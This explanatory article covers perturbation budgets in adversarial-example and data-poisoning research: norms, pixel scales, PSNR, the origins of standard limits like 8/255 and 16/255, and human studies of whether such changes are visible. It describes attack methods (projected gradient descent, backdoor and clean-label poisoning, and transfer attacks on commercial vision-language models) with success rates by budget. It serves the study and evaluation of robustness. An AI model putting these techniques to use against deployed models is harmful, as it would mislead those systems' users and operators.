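# Perturbation budgets for adversarial and poisoned images: imperceptibility limits and Gaussian noise baselines

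## What is a perturbation budget, and in what units is it written?

A perturbation budget is the largest change that an attacker may make to a single image. Researchers use the term when they study attacks on image classifiers, which are programs that assign a picture a label such as "cat" or "stop sign". Most classifiers today are neural networks, which use the picture's colour values to compute a score for each possible label and return the label with the highest score. By adding the right faint pattern to a photograph of a cat, an attacker can often make another label score highest, while a person still sees a cat. Without a limit on the pattern, a changed label would mean little, because the attacker could repaint the cat as a dog and "dog" would then be the correct label.

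An attacker can alter images before or after the classifier is trained. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a vocabulary published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, uses "evasion" for altering an image that the trained classifier is about to label, and "data poisoning" for inserting or modifying some of the images from which the classifier will learn. An image altered for evasion is called an adversarial image or, more often, an "adversarial example", a term that also covers sound and text. Poisoning needs a limit on the share of training images that the attacker may touch, as well as on the size of each change. In clean-label poisoning the attacker has no control over the labels, so an altered picture of a cat keeps the label "cat", and a person who inspects it should find nothing wrong with that label. In a backdoor attack, the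 attacker plants a pattern in training images and later adds the same pattern to the image that the trained classifier is meant to mislabel.

In symbols, let x be the original image, written as a long list of colour values, and δ the list of changes. The attacker at test time looks for the δ that solves

maximise L(x + δ, y) subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

where y is the true label, L is a number that grows as the classifier's answer gets worse, the double bars stand for some measure of size, and ε is the budget. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, found essentially this rule behind well over fifty papers on defences. There is another way to set up the problem. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, fix the wrong label they want and search for the smallest δ that produces it. Their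 method has no ε at all, and what comes out is a distance for each image. An average distance of 0.5 and a budget of 0.5 are therefore different things, even in the same units.

### What the limit is for

A limit can serve at least three aims, and it is easy to slide from one to another without noticing.

A perturbation budget may be meant to keep the change invisible, so that a person who compares the altered image with the original cannot tell them apart. Gilmer and colleagues prefer the word "indistinguishable" for this, because it reminds the reader that there is an original to compare with.

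A perturbation may only need to keep the image unsuspicious, so that someone who sees the altered image alone takes it for an ordinary one. The altered image then doesn't have to resemble the original. Gilmer and colleagues imagine a group of banned people trying to get past face-recognition cameras while guards watch the entrance. Any disguise will do, however different it is from the wearer's own face, as long as it looks to the guards like a real and mostly uncovered face.

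A perturbation budget may instead be meant to keep the image's label correct. In that case, viewers can notice the tampering, but the image must still show what its label names. For example, someone pirating a pay-per-view boxing match may alter the video to get it past an automatic copyright filter, and the audience will tolerate odd cropping or an added border as long as it can follow the fight.

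An invisible change to an ordinary, correctly labelled image also achieves the other two aims, an unsuspicious image and a true label. But a visible change can achieve those two aims as well. A grainy photograph of a cat is unsuspicious and correctly labelled, even though anyone can see the grain when the clean version is beside it. A convincing photograph of a dog labelled "cat" is unsuspicious only until somebody reads the label. Gilmer and colleagues looked for a real product or service whose attacker would strictly need invisibility and found none. They argue that attackers often gain from subtlety, but will usually settle for a visible change if they can't make an invisible one. For poisoned images, invisibility probably matters even less relative to the other two aims, because a person checking a training set normally sees each image with its label and has no clean copy to compare it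 with.

The literature is imprecise about what a perturbation budget guarantees. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) choose their set of allowed changes so that it "captures perceptual similarity between images". Vassilev and colleagues write that changes must be small enough for a person to recognise the image correctly, which confuses changes that people can't see with changes that leave the true label intact. Some recent work is more careful. *Vision-Language Model Confidence Is Not a Property of the Answer* (2026) uses the now customary limit of 8/255 and explicitly makes "no claim of invisibility". *RAID* (2025), a benchmark for detectors of AI-generated images, uses 8/255, 16/255 and 32/255 as attack bounds without calling the results imperceptible.

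### Three ways to measure a change

A computer stores a colour image as three numbers per pixel, for red, green and blue. A 32×32 image therefore has 3,072 values and a 224×224 image has 150,528. The perturbation δ has one entry for each value, and a norm reduces these entries to a single number.

The L0 norm is the number of changed entries, regardless of how much each one changed. For colour images, this number depends on what is treated as an entry. Carlini and Wagner count a pixel once if any of its three colours differs, while an earlier attack they compare with theirs counts each colour separately. A pixel changed in all three colours therefore counts as 1 under the first convention and 3 under the second.

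The L2 norm is the straight-line distance, √(δ₁² + δ₂² + … + δₙ²). An L2 budget lets the attacker change a few values a lot or many values slightly.

The L∞ norm is the largest absolute entry, max |δᵢ|. An L∞ limit lets every value in the image move by up to ε at once, which gives an attacker a lot of freedom. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) shows why with a classifier that multiplies each of n values by a weight and adds up the results. If the weights have average size m and the attacker moves every value by ε in the direction of its weight's sign, the sum shifts by εmn. The effect therefore grows with n, while the L∞ size of the change stays at ε. With weights of average size 0.01, a change of 8/255 to every value of a 224×224 RGB image shifts the sum by about 47.

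A perturbation's L2 size is at least its L∞ size and at most √n times its L∞ size, where n is the number of values in the image. McNeal and Ratan Murty (2025), in *Targeted perturbations reveal brain-like local coding axes*, use the upper bound to match two attacks on models of the visual brain. For 224×224 colour images, an L∞ limit of 3/255 allows an L2 size of at most 4.6, which they round to 5 and adopt as their L2 limit. But perturbations with the same L∞ size can differ widely in L2 size. In an image of that size, changing a single value by 8/255 gives an L2 size of 0.03, while changing every value by 8/255 gives 12.2.

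A perturbation budget means little without its norm, and budgets in different norms can't be ranked by visibility from the numbers alone. For *Analyzing Physical Adversarial Example Threats to Machine Learning in Election Systems* (2026), six US election security experts looked at physical adversarial examples and chose, by majority vote, the noise levels they considered imperceptible: 16/255 in L∞, 2 in L2 and 20 in L1 (the sum of the absolute changes).

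### Keeping an attack inside the limit

Projected gradient descent, the standard attack, enforces the limit through its projection step. The attacker first computes the gradient, which gives for every colour value the direction of change that most increases the classifier's error, and takes a small step in that direction. If the step carries δ outside the allowed set, projection replaces it with the nearest point inside. The attacker then repeats the process.

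Projection depends on the norm. Under an L∞ limit, the attacker clips each entry of δ to the range [−ε, ε]. Under an L2 limit, if ‖δ‖₂ exceeds ε, the attacker multiplies δ by ε/‖δ‖₂, which makes the pattern fainter without changing its shape. The fast gradient sign method of Goodfellow and colleagues is the special case of a single L∞ step of length ε, so it needs no projection.

The altered image must also contain only valid colours. A value of 250 on a scale that ends at 255 can rise by only 5 levels, whatever ε allows, so the attacker clips x + δ to the valid range. Clipping can only shrink the change, so very bright and very dark areas receive less than the full budget. Carlini and Wagner found that clipping during the search can also disrupt some algorithms. One of their alternatives is to write δ as ½(tanh w + 1) − x and search over w, since every value of w gives a valid colour.

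An attack computes with fractions, but image files usually store each value in eight bits, as a whole number from 0 to 255, so the last step is rounding. Carlini and Wagner round every value to the nearest whole level and accept that this makes the attack slightly worse. Where the loss matters, they adjust one value at a time until the attack works again, a search that never failed for their attacks. Earlier researchers mostly ignored the problem, which was safe because rounding rarely changes the outcome at ε = 0.1. Rounding can also push a change past the limit, which is a practical reason to write budgets as whole numbers over 255. A limit of 8/255 is exactly 8 levels, so a change to a stored image that is within the limit stays within it after rounding. A limit of 0.03 is 7.65 levels, so a change of the full amount rounds up to 8 and exceeds the limit.

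### Three pixel scales

The numerical size of a change depends on the scale used for pixel values. Stored files use values from 0 to 255. Most papers divide these by 255 to get a scale from 0 to 1, so a change of 8 levels becomes 8/255, or 0.0314. This also divides L2 sizes by 255 but leaves L0 counts unchanged. *The Deployment Gap in AI Media Detection* (2026) expresses a limit of 16/255 as about 6.3% of the dynamic range.

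Many networks then require standardised values. For each colour channel, the programmer subtracts the mean over the training images and divides by the standard deviation, s. Subtracting the mean doesn't affect the difference between two values, so a change of δ on the 0-to-1 scale becomes δ/s. If s is 0.25, a limit of 8/255 becomes about 0.125. The red, green and blue channels generally have different standard deviations, so a uniform limit on the 0-to-1 scale becomes three slightly different limits. The formula for McNeal and Ratan Murty's L∞ attack allows for this by including a separate ε for each channel.

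The ε values in Goodfellow and colleagues' paper are easy to misread because they are on different scales. For handwritten digits, ε is 0.25 on the 0-to-1 scale. For CIFAR-10, a set of 32×32 photographs, ε is 0.1 after preprocessing that left the values with a standard deviation of roughly 0.5, and it can't be converted into stored levels without the details of that preprocessing. For a larger photograph, ε is 0.007, which corresponds to the smallest step of an 8-bit file after the network's conversion to real numbers. On the 0-to-1 scale the smallest step is 1/255, or 0.0039, so a reader who assumed that scale would think the attack changed each value by nearly two levels when it changed each by one.

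Even careful papers can contain conversion errors. *Selection of Source Images Heavily Influences the Effectiveness of Adversarial Attacks* (Ozbulak, Anzaku and colleagues, 2021) helpfully marks every ε with its scale, but it gives 0.2 and 0.3 as approximately 45 and 67 out of 255, when the correct values are 51 and 76.5. The paper correctly converts its own limit of 0.15 to 38.

### Gaussian noise, mean squared error and PSNR

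A program adds Gaussian noise to an image by drawing an independent random number for each colour value from a normal distribution with mean zero, then adding the number to that value. The standard deviation σ (variance σ²) sets the typical size of these numbers. About 68% of them fall within σ of zero and about 95% within 2σ.

Papers report either the standard deviation (σ) or the variance of Gaussian noise, and mistaking one for the other can greatly change the noise level. On the 0-to-1 scale, noise with a variance of 0.01 has a σ of 0.1, or 25.5 levels on the 0-to-255 scale, while noise with a σ of 0.01 moves values by only about 2.5 levels. Converting from the 0-to-1 scale to the 0-to-255 scale multiplies σ by 255 and the variance by 255² = 65,025. Ozbulak and colleagues, for example, use noise with σ = 10 on the 0-to-255 scale, which is a variance of 100. On the 0-to-1 scale, the same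 noise has a σ of 0.039 and a variance of 0.0015.

Gaussian noise is unbounded, so it must be clipped to guarantee an L∞ limit. Ozbulak and colleagues clip theirs to ±38 levels, which is 3.8 standard deviations. This changes about 22 of the 150,528 values in a typical image, so the noise is still Gaussian for practical purposes.

Mean squared error, or MSE, is the average of the squared changes. It equals the square of the L2 size divided by n, and for Gaussian noise it comes to about σ², before any clipping to valid colours. Peak signal-to-noise ratio, or PSNR, puts it on a decibel scale:

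PSNR = 10 · log₁₀(MAX² / MSE)

In the PSNR formula, MAX is the top of the pixel scale, 255 or 1. Both scales give the same PSNR, because switching between them multiplies MAX² and the MSE by the same factor. Standardised values have no natural maximum, so it is best to convert them back to one of these scales before calculating PSNR. A higher PSNR means a smaller change, and halving every change adds about 6 dB. Lossy compression of 8-bit images typically gives between 30 and 50 dB, and changing every value by one level gives 48.1 dB. PSNR does not depend on where in the image the changes fall, but scores such as SSIM and LPIPS try to account for this.

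The table converts three common L∞ limits for colour images on the assumption that every value moves by the full amount.

| L∞ limit | On the 0–1 scale | L2 size, 32×32 | L2 size, 224×224 | MSE (0–255 scale) | PSNR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4/255 | 0.0157 | 0.87 | 6.1 | 16 | 36.1 dB |
| 8/255 | 0.0314 | 1.74 | 12.2 | 64 | 30.1 dB |
| 16/255 | 0.0627 | 3.48 | 24.3 | 256 | 24.0 dB |

Real attacks usually have somewhat smaller L2 sizes and higher PSNR than these values, because some entries of δ are smaller than ε in magnitude and clipping reduces others. The difference is sometimes large. The attack in *The Deployment Gap in AI Media Detection* has a limit of 16/255 but changes only a horizontal band covering 22% of the image's height. Even if every value in the band changes by the full 16/255, the PSNR over the whole image is 30.6 dB, slightly higher than if every value in the image changed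 by 8/255.

The per-value change that an L2 limit allows depends on image size, while PSNR is independent of it. An L2 limit of 5, spread evenly, moves each value of a 224×224 image by about 3 levels and each value of a 32×32 image by 23. Whether noise and an attack are the same size also depends on the measure. Gaussian noise with σ = 8 levels matches the 8/255 row in PSNR and very nearly in L2 size, but about a third of its values move by more than 8 levels.

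### The just-noticeable difference

Unlike the quantities so far, which describe the file, the just-noticeable difference describes what a viewer can perceive. *Just Noticeable Difference Modeling for Deep Visual Features* (2026) defines it as the smallest change that people can perceive, or equivalently the largest they miss, under a given viewing condition. Image-quality researchers usually set the cut-off at the lowest level of distortion that observers have a 50% probability of perceiving, as in *JPEG AIC2026* (2026), so a change of exactly one just-noticeable difference is far from invisible. To estimate how many people would miss a given distortion, researchers collect thresholds from a group of observers, fit a curve to them, and read off the share who would not notice it.

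The threshold also varies with the image. The generalised form of Weber's law, a classical approximation, puts it at kX + c, where X is signal strength, k is a constant for the kind of stimulus, and c accounts for very weak signals. If this holds even roughly for brightness, the same 8-level change is easier to see in some parts of a picture than in others, so a uniform ε cannot correspond to a uniform number of just-noticeable differences.

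*Evaluation of Objective Image Quality Metrics for High-Fidelity Image Compression* (2025) lists display size, viewing distance, ambient lighting and whether people see one image or two among the conditions that shift the visibility threshold, and recommends reporting them with any threshold. Papers on attacks rarely tie their ε to a measured threshold. McNeal and Ratan Murty are a partial exception. They ran a pilot experiment in which people tried to tell images apart, and used the results to set their L2 limit of 5 below the threshold for detecting noise.

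## How were the standard limits chosen?

Most of the limits in use today come from a few papers published between 2013 and 2017. Several of those papers give no reason for their numbers, and the work in the earliest one did not require a numerical limit.

### The first papers, 2013 to 2015

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) introduced the term "adversarial examples" in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They picked a wrong label and searched for the smallest L2 change that made a network return it, while keeping every pixel value between 0 and 1. They reported the size of the change as the square root of the mean squared error, which doesn't grow with the size of the image. For 64 photographs and AlexNet, a classifier trained on the photograph collection ImageNet, the average was 0.0065, or about 1.7 levels out of 255. Handwritten digits needed larger changes, between 0.058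 and 0.14 depending on the network, or 15 to 36 levels. Szegedy and colleagues described the changes they found as imperceptible, but they didn't set a limit in advance.

Goodfellow and colleagues had to choose a limit, ε, because their fast gradient sign method uses it as the size of its single step. In 2014, they based their argument on the precision of the camera or file. An 8-bit image discards everything below 1/255 of the range, so a sensible classifier shouldn't change its answer when every value moves by less than that. They therefore used an ε of 0.007 in their photograph example, which corresponds to the smallest change the file can record.

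"Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples" used a limit of 0.25 for digits, on a pixel scale from 0 to 1. That is about 64 levels, more than any sensor discards, so the paper gave a different argument in a footnote. The pixels of a scanned digit are nearly all "ink" or "no ink". If each pixel may change by 0.25, a blank one stays below 0.25 and an inked one above 0.75, and people can still read the digit without difficulty. The paper gave no reason for its CIFAR-10 limit of 0.1.

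Two papers from 2015 chose their limits in other ways. *The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings* (2015) describes an attack that turns a few pixels of a digit fully on. It limits the change to 14.5% of the pixels, the point where the success rate levelled off at about 97%. In *Foveation-Based Mechanisms Alleviate Adversarial Examples*, Luo, Boix and colleagues (2015) estimated when a change becomes visible by looking through a few hundred altered photographs themselves. They put the threshold at about 15 levels for the fast gradient sign method and at an L∞ size of 100 for the smallest-change search of Szegedy and colleagues, which concentrates its changes on the object. They called the numbers a rough estimate that depends heavily on the image and the network.

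### From 16 levels to 8/255

The limit of 16 comes from Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial Examples in the Physical World*. They attacked Inception v3, another ImageNet classifier, on 50,000 photographs with ε from 2 to 128 levels. At the top of that range, the single-step attack distorted the pictures so much that people couldn't recognise them either. For the rest of the paper, in which they printed altered images and photographed them with a phone, they kept ε at 16 or below because changes of that size are "only perceived as a small noise (if perceived at all)" and the attacks still caused many errors.

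Carlini and Wagner, writing in the same year, had to choose norms but not an ε. They used L0, L2 and L∞ because most existing work used one of the three, and they declined to judge which is closest to human perception.

The limits of 0.3 for digits and 8 levels for CIFAR-10 appear together in the 2017 paper by Mądry and colleagues. Their defence, adversarial training, attacks each training image within the limit, ε, and then trains the network on the result, so ε has to be fixed before training starts. They explain why they use the L∞ norm, which earlier work had treated as a natural choice, but not how they chose either number. They do point out that 0.5 is a ceiling for digits, because an attacker who can change every pixel by more than that can turn the whole image a uniform grey. This makes an earlier paper's report of 70% accuracy at ε = 0.7 hard to believe.

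*Attacking the Madry Defense Model with L1-based Adversarial Examples* (2017) reports retraining the digit network at every limit from 0.1 to 1.0 in steps of 0.1. Training failed at every limit above 0.3. The paper attributes this to the distortion being clearly perceptible, which is an odd explanation, since a change of 0.3, or 76 levels, is also easy to see. The experiment suggests that 0.3 was about the largest limit at which this defence worked, but Mądry and colleagues don't say whether they chose it for that reason.

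Also in 2017, Google Brain ran a contest at NIPS, the machine-learning conference now called NeurIPS, in which teams submitted attacks and defences for ImageNet-style photographs. According to *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and colleagues, 2018), for each batch of 100 images the organisers drew ε at random from 4/255, 8/255, 12/255 and 16/255, passed it to the attacking program, and projected the returned images into the allowed range. The report doesn't justify the four values, but its first three authors had used 16/255 as their upper limit the year before the contest, so the top value very probably comes from there.

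The 2016 wording, "if perceived at all", was cautious. *CAAD 2018* (2018), which describes an entry to a follow-up contest with the same range of 4 to 16, states that the rule was meant to ensure that the distortions were visually imperceptible. No new test of what people can see supported this stronger claim.

Most of the contest's range of limits also fell out of use. The attack in *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum* (2017), which won both attack tracks, had to work at every ε from 4 to 16. *On the Effectiveness of Low Frequency Perturbations* (2019) later calls 16/255 the "competition distortion bound". It uses 32/255 for targeted attacks, which aim for one particular wrong label and had done much worse than untargeted attacks in the contest.

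The limits for testing defences became standard with a public ranking, *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020). It uses 8/255 in L∞ and 0.5 in L2 for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, and 4/255 in L∞ for ImageNet. *RobustBench* justifies all of these in one sentence, which says that the thresholds are established in the literature and were chosen so that the true label should stay the same.

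### Testing the reasons

The table sorts the limits by the kind of reason that came with them. Sizes in levels are out of 255.

| Limit | Size in levels | Source | Reason given |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.007, photographs | 1 | Goodfellow and colleagues | Sensor precision |
| 0.25, digits | 64 | Goodfellow and colleagues | Label preservation |
| 14.5% of pixels, digits | up to 255 each | *The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings* | Attack difficulty |
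| 16, photographs | 16 | Kurakin and colleagues, 2016 | Authors' inspection, attack difficulty |
| 0.3, digits | 76 | Mądry and colleagues | None for the number |
| 8, CIFAR-10 | 8 | Mądry and colleagues | None for the number |
| 4/255, ImageNet | 4 | Croce and colleagues | Comparability, label preservation |
| L2 of 0.5, CIFAR-10 | 2.3 if spread evenly | Croce and colleagues | Comparability, label preservation |

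Sensor precision is the clearest of these reasons, but it can justify only a limit of about 1/255. Taken strictly, it covers only changes smaller than one level, because an 8-bit file can store a change of exactly one level. Attacks can still succeed within such a small limit. Carlini and Wagner fooled Inception v3 by altering only the lowest bit of each pixel. *It Takes Little to Rewrite Perception* (2026), which attacks models that answer questions about pictures, also includes a setting of 1/255, where each value can change by at most one level.

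Luo and colleagues settled on a limit of about 15 by inspecting images. Kurakin and colleagues settled on 16 the same way, and *Optimal Transport as a Defense Against Adversarial Attacks* (2021) did so for CIFAR-10. But Luo and colleagues treated 15 as the point where a viewer starts to notice the change, while Kurakin and colleagues accepted 16 because what the viewer notices is minor. None of the three reports a controlled viewing test behind its figure. The gap between Luo and colleagues' own estimates of 15 and 100 shows that the threshold depends on the pattern, so a limit chosen for one attack may not suit another.

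Label preservation works well as a justification for digits because, at any ε below 0.5, a cut-off halfway between black and white recovers every pixel that started out fully black or fully white. The same reasoning supports 0.25, 0.3 and 0.45, so it doesn't determine a specific value. Whether a limit preserves the label also depends on the norm. Mądry and colleagues show digits altered by an L2 attack of size 4.5 and remark that even a person could be confused. An L∞ limit of 0.3 on a 784-pixel digit allows an L2 size of up to 8.4, nearly twice as much, yet the digit stays legible because no single pixel can change from blank to ink.

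Photographs have no such halfway point, so the ink argument doesn't apply to CIFAR-10. Croce and colleagues say that researchers chose the thresholds in the literature to keep the label, but the 2017 paper behind the 8/255 limit contains no check of this for CIFAR-10. Their claim is better read as an assumption, and it doesn't fully hold. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024), Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues estimate that about a tenth of CIFAR-10 images attacked at 8/255 no longer fit their label.

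Benchmarks have good reason to use a common limit, because if one team tests its defence at 4/255 and another at 8/255, nobody can say which defence is better. Adversarial training adds another reason to keep the same limit, since a network trained at 8/255 is meant to be tested at 8/255. Croce and colleagues chose their limits to match the ones that the submitted defences trained on, and they note that researchers routinely test new attacks on the published networks of Mądry and colleagues. A limit can therefore stay in use for years whether or not it was a good choice originally.

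*Should Adversarial Attacks Use Pixel p-Norm?* (Sen, Zhu and colleagues, 2019) surveyed 32 papers and found that 27, each with over 100 citations, measured attacks with pixel norms. About 20% of the 27 assumed without evidence that the norm matches human perception, 50% used it because other papers did, and the rest gave no justification. The survey covered the choice of norm but not the value of ε, which is probably no better justified. Sen and colleagues also ran an experiment with human viewers, and the results contradict the assumption that the norm matches human perception.

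Following precedent also means using limits that nobody has matched to each other. RobustBench's limits for CIFAR-10, for example, are 8/255 for the change in each value and 0.5 for the L2 size of the whole change. Changing every value by 8/255 gives an L2 size of 1.74, over three times the L2 limit. Both limits may well be small enough to keep most labels, but they can't both mark the point where labels start to fail, or where people start to notice, unless the shape of the change matters a great deal.

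Attack difficulty is the least satisfactory reason for a limit, because it sets the limit by what the attacker needs. The 14.5% cap on altered pixels was chosen this way, but it can be mistaken for a limit on human perception. *The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings* also reports that people still classify the digits correctly when the distortion is below 14.29%. But that figure is the most the attack can change under the cap, since it alters two pixels at a time and stops after 112 of the 784 pixels, or 14.29%. The result shows that people could read the images the attack produced, but not how much more distortion they could have tolerated.

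### A fixed limit or the smallest change

Researchers can avoid choosing ε by using a method from 2013 that measures how much each image must change before the classifier fails. The NeurIPS 2018 Adversarial Vision Challenge scored defences this way. *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* (2019) describes the winning entry. The perturbations needed to fool it had an average L2 distance 11.41% larger than those needed to fool the runner-up.

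Fixed limits and smallest distances are two summaries of the same data. Let dᵢ be the size of the smallest change that fools the classifier on image i, with dᵢ = 0 if it already gets the clean image wrong. Accuracy at a fixed limit is then

A(ε) = the share of images with dᵢ > ε

and the area under this curve from 0 up to some maximum M is the average of min(dᵢ, M). With M large enough, the area is just the average smallest distance.

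Testing at a single limit can miss much of this curve. Suppose fooling classifier P takes a change of 7 levels on every image, while fooling classifier Q takes 2 levels on half of them and 20 on the other half. At 4/255, P scores 100% and Q scores 50%. At 8/255, P scores zero and Q still scores 50%. Q has the higher average distance, 11 levels to 7, although half of its images are very easy to attack. Mądry and colleagues plotted accuracy over a range of limits, and their digit network behaves like P. It was trained at 0.3, holds up well to that limit, and drops sharply soon after, which a score at 0.3 alone would not show.

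Measuring the smallest change that makes a model mislabel an image also has problems. Computing this distance exactly is usually infeasible, so a reported distance is only the smallest that some attack found. Accuracy at a fixed limit has the same weakness, since a better attack might lower it. An image that has only just crossed into the wrong label is also fragile, and Kurakin and colleagues note in the competition report that rounding to 8 bits can sometimes undo the attack. An attacker with a fixed budget can use all of it to move the image well past the decision boundary. Measuring the smallest distance avoids the choice of a limit but still requires choosing a norm.

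*Optimal Transport as a Defense Against Adversarial Attacks* scores defences by the area under the accuracy curve, which still requires choosing a maximum perturbation size. For CIFAR-10 it suggests either 16, above which it says changes become visible, or 30, above which it says people can no longer recognise the class. Both limits come from looking at examples, and 30 seems high compared with the estimate of Bartoldson and colleagues. The paper is still more careful than most, because it sets separate limits for visibility and for recognising the class.

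*VIP* (2025), an attack that hides parts of a picture from vision-language models (models that take images and text and reply in text), drops the fixed limit in its main experiments. The unlimited version produced images of higher measured quality than a version held to an L∞ limit of 0.2. *VIP* attributes this to changes being easier to see in uniform areas than in textured ones, so a single limit for the whole image can push the attack towards more visible changes. The comparison is lenient, though, because a limit of 0.2 lets each pixel value change by up to 51 of 255 levels.

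### Limits in 2025 and 2026

The default limits for ordinary classifiers have barely changed. Bartoldson and colleagues still used RobustBench's limit of 8/255 in 2024, when they reached 74% accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10, then a record. Limits are higher for classifiers that detect AI-generated images, up to 32/255 in *RAID*.

For vision-language models, the limit mostly depends on what the attacker knows. *VEAttack* (2025) covers the whole range. It uses 2/255 or 4/255 when the attacker has access to the model's vision encoder, the part that turns the picture into numbers. For transfer attacks, in which the attacker builds the altered image on one network and uses it against another, it uses 8/255 between versions of CLIP, a popular encoder, and 16/255 between CLIP and other kinds of encoder. The paper's stated reason for each limit is that earlier papers used it.

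*It Takes Little to Rewrite Perception* explains why perturbation limits can be so low when the attacker has full access to the model. It tests limits from 1/255 to 16/255 and needs at most 4/255 for its main result, making a model respond as if the picture contained chosen content that isn't there. The attacker works directly on the target model, and the altered image doesn't have to fool any other model or survive compression or rescaling. The paper states that its reported ε doesn't include the extra perturbation these requirements would add.

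Attackers of commercial models can't see inside them, so they need larger perturbations to succeed often. *Frequency-Domain Regularized Adversarial Alignment for Transferable Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (2026) tests several limits on GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash. The average success rate was 4.0% at 4/255, 28.3% at 8/255, 60.0% at 16/255 and 80.0% at 32/255. The paper uses 16/255 as its default because smaller limits make the attack too difficult, and it describes 32/255 as far above the conventional range for imperceptible changes. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio also weighed difficulty against visibility in 2016, but they based the upper limit on a judgement about the images rather than on convention.

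Recent attacks also borrow directly from earlier work. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting*, use 16/255 by default, take their evaluation protocol from an earlier attack, and take their photographs from the 2017 competition's dataset. *Improving Adversarial Transferability in MLLMs via Dynamic Vision-Language Alignment Attack* (2025) also uses 16/255 in every experiment. *Grounding-Driven Attack* (2026) instead uses 8/255 for transfer attacks, though it only tries to make the model's description wrong, which is easier than making the model give a particular description.

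The 16/255 limit has so far not come down as attacks have improved, as it should have if difficulty were its main justification. Zhao and colleagues raised the success rate against GPT-6 Astra from 40% to 60% and against Claude Sonnet 5.5 from 85% to 97%, all at 16/255. They could presumably have tried a smaller limit on Claude, but they had less room to do so on GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol, where every transfer attack they tested stayed weak at 4/255.

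## Can people see changes within the standard limits?

People can often see changes within the standard limits. In the few tests with viewers, many people noticed changes of 8/255, and most noticed changes of 16/255 when the original was beside the altered image. Reported rates at 8/255 range from 27% to over 80%, partly because the studies used different images and attacks and counted different things.

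### Four studies at fixed limits

Redgrave and Czajka (2025), in *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy*, recruited 330 people online and asked each of them to judge 50 bird images of 224×224 pixels. These were ten photographs, each shown clean and after attacks at L∞ limits of 1/255, 2/255, 4/255 and 8/255. Participants first saw a clean image paired with one altered at 8/255, then a similar pair at 1/255 to warn them that some changes would be hard to spot. They almost always missed changes at 1/255, but identified images as altered more than half the time at 4/255 and over 80% of the time at 8/255. Redgrave and Czajka suggest that attacks at 8/255 may be too easy to notice to count as real successes.

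Zhao and colleagues got much lower detection rates in a small study of M-Attack-V2, their 2026 attack on commercial vision-language models. Viewers saw 50 images in random order, half of them altered, and labelled each one "perturbed" or "clean". Across ten groups, viewers flagged an average of 42% of the altered images at 16/255 and 27.4% at 8/255.

In the other two studies, viewers had the original in front of them. Shah, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *On the Robustness of Human Pose Estimation*, attacked programs that locate a person's joints in a picture. In an extended version of the paper, they showed 36 people 31 pairs of images, always with the original on the left. Viewers gave a 1 if they saw no difference, a 2 if they saw a difference that didn't annoy them, and a 3 if they saw one that did. The mean rating rose from 1.14 at 1/255 to 1.96 at 8/255 and 2.54 at 16/255.

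Shah and colleagues fit a normal curve to these ratings to estimate the chance that a viewer sees a difference, but their estimates are probably too low. They seem to count only the part of the curve above 2, although a rating of 2 already means that the viewer saw something. At 4/255 the mean rating is 1.44, which requires at least 22% of the ratings to be 2 or 3, but they give the chance of a visible difference as 17%.

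*An h-space Based Adversarial Attack for Protection Against Few-shot Personalization* (2025) is about noise that people can add to their photographs to stop image generators from learning their faces. For each limit, 26 volunteers viewed 30 side-by-side pairs of portraits and either chose the image they thought was perturbed or answered that both were the same.

The table shows how often viewers noticed the change, by each paper's own count.

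| Study | Viewing | 4/255 | 8/255 | 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Redgrave and Czajka | Single image | over 50% | over 80% | not tested |
| Zhao and colleagues | Single image | not tested | 27.4% | 42% |
| Shah and colleagues | Beside the original | 17% | 48% | 78% |
| *An h-space Based Adversarial Attack for Protection Against Few-shot Personalization* | Beside the original | 35% | 60.8% | 88.3% |

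### Hits, false alarms and d′

The percentages for single images are hit rates, meaning the share of altered images that viewers flag as altered. A hit rate depends on how ready people are to say "perturbed" as well as on what they can see. A viewer could score 100% by flagging every image or zero by flagging none, regardless of how visible the noise is. To separate readiness to flag from ability to see the changes, a researcher also needs the false-alarm rate, the share of clean images that viewers flag.

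The sensitivity index d′ ("d-prime") combines the two rates. It comes from a simple model of the viewer, in which every image gives some impression of oddness. For clean images these impressions follow a bell curve, and for altered images they follow the same curve shifted upwards. The viewer flags any image whose oddness exceeds a personal cut-off. A stricter cut-off lowers hits and false alarms together, but it doesn't change the distance between the curves. That distance, in standard deviations, is

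d′ = z(H) − z(F)

where H is the hit rate, F is the false-alarm rate, and z(p) is the point on a standard normal curve with a share p of the area below it. If viewers can't tell altered images from clean ones at all, H equals F and d′ is zero.

Zhao and colleagues report both rates. Their viewers correctly recognised 98% of the clean images in the 16/255 test and 93.1% in the 8/255 test, so the false-alarm rates were 2% and 6.9%. This gives

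at 16/255: d′ = z(0.42) − z(0.02) = −0.20 + 2.05 = 1.85

at 8/255: d′ = z(0.274) − z(0.069) = −0.60 + 1.48 = 0.88

Zhao and colleagues take the 42% to mean that 58% of the altered images pass a human check. But their viewers were very reluctant to flag images, and flagged only 2% of the clean ones. If they had been equally willing to give either answer, the model predicts that they would have caught about 82% of the altered images at 16/255 and 67% at 8/255, but would also have flagged 18% and 33% of the clean ones. These figures are rough because a 2% false-alarm rate amounts to only half an image per viewer. If the true rate were 1% or 4%, d′ at 16/255 would be 2.1 or 1.5.

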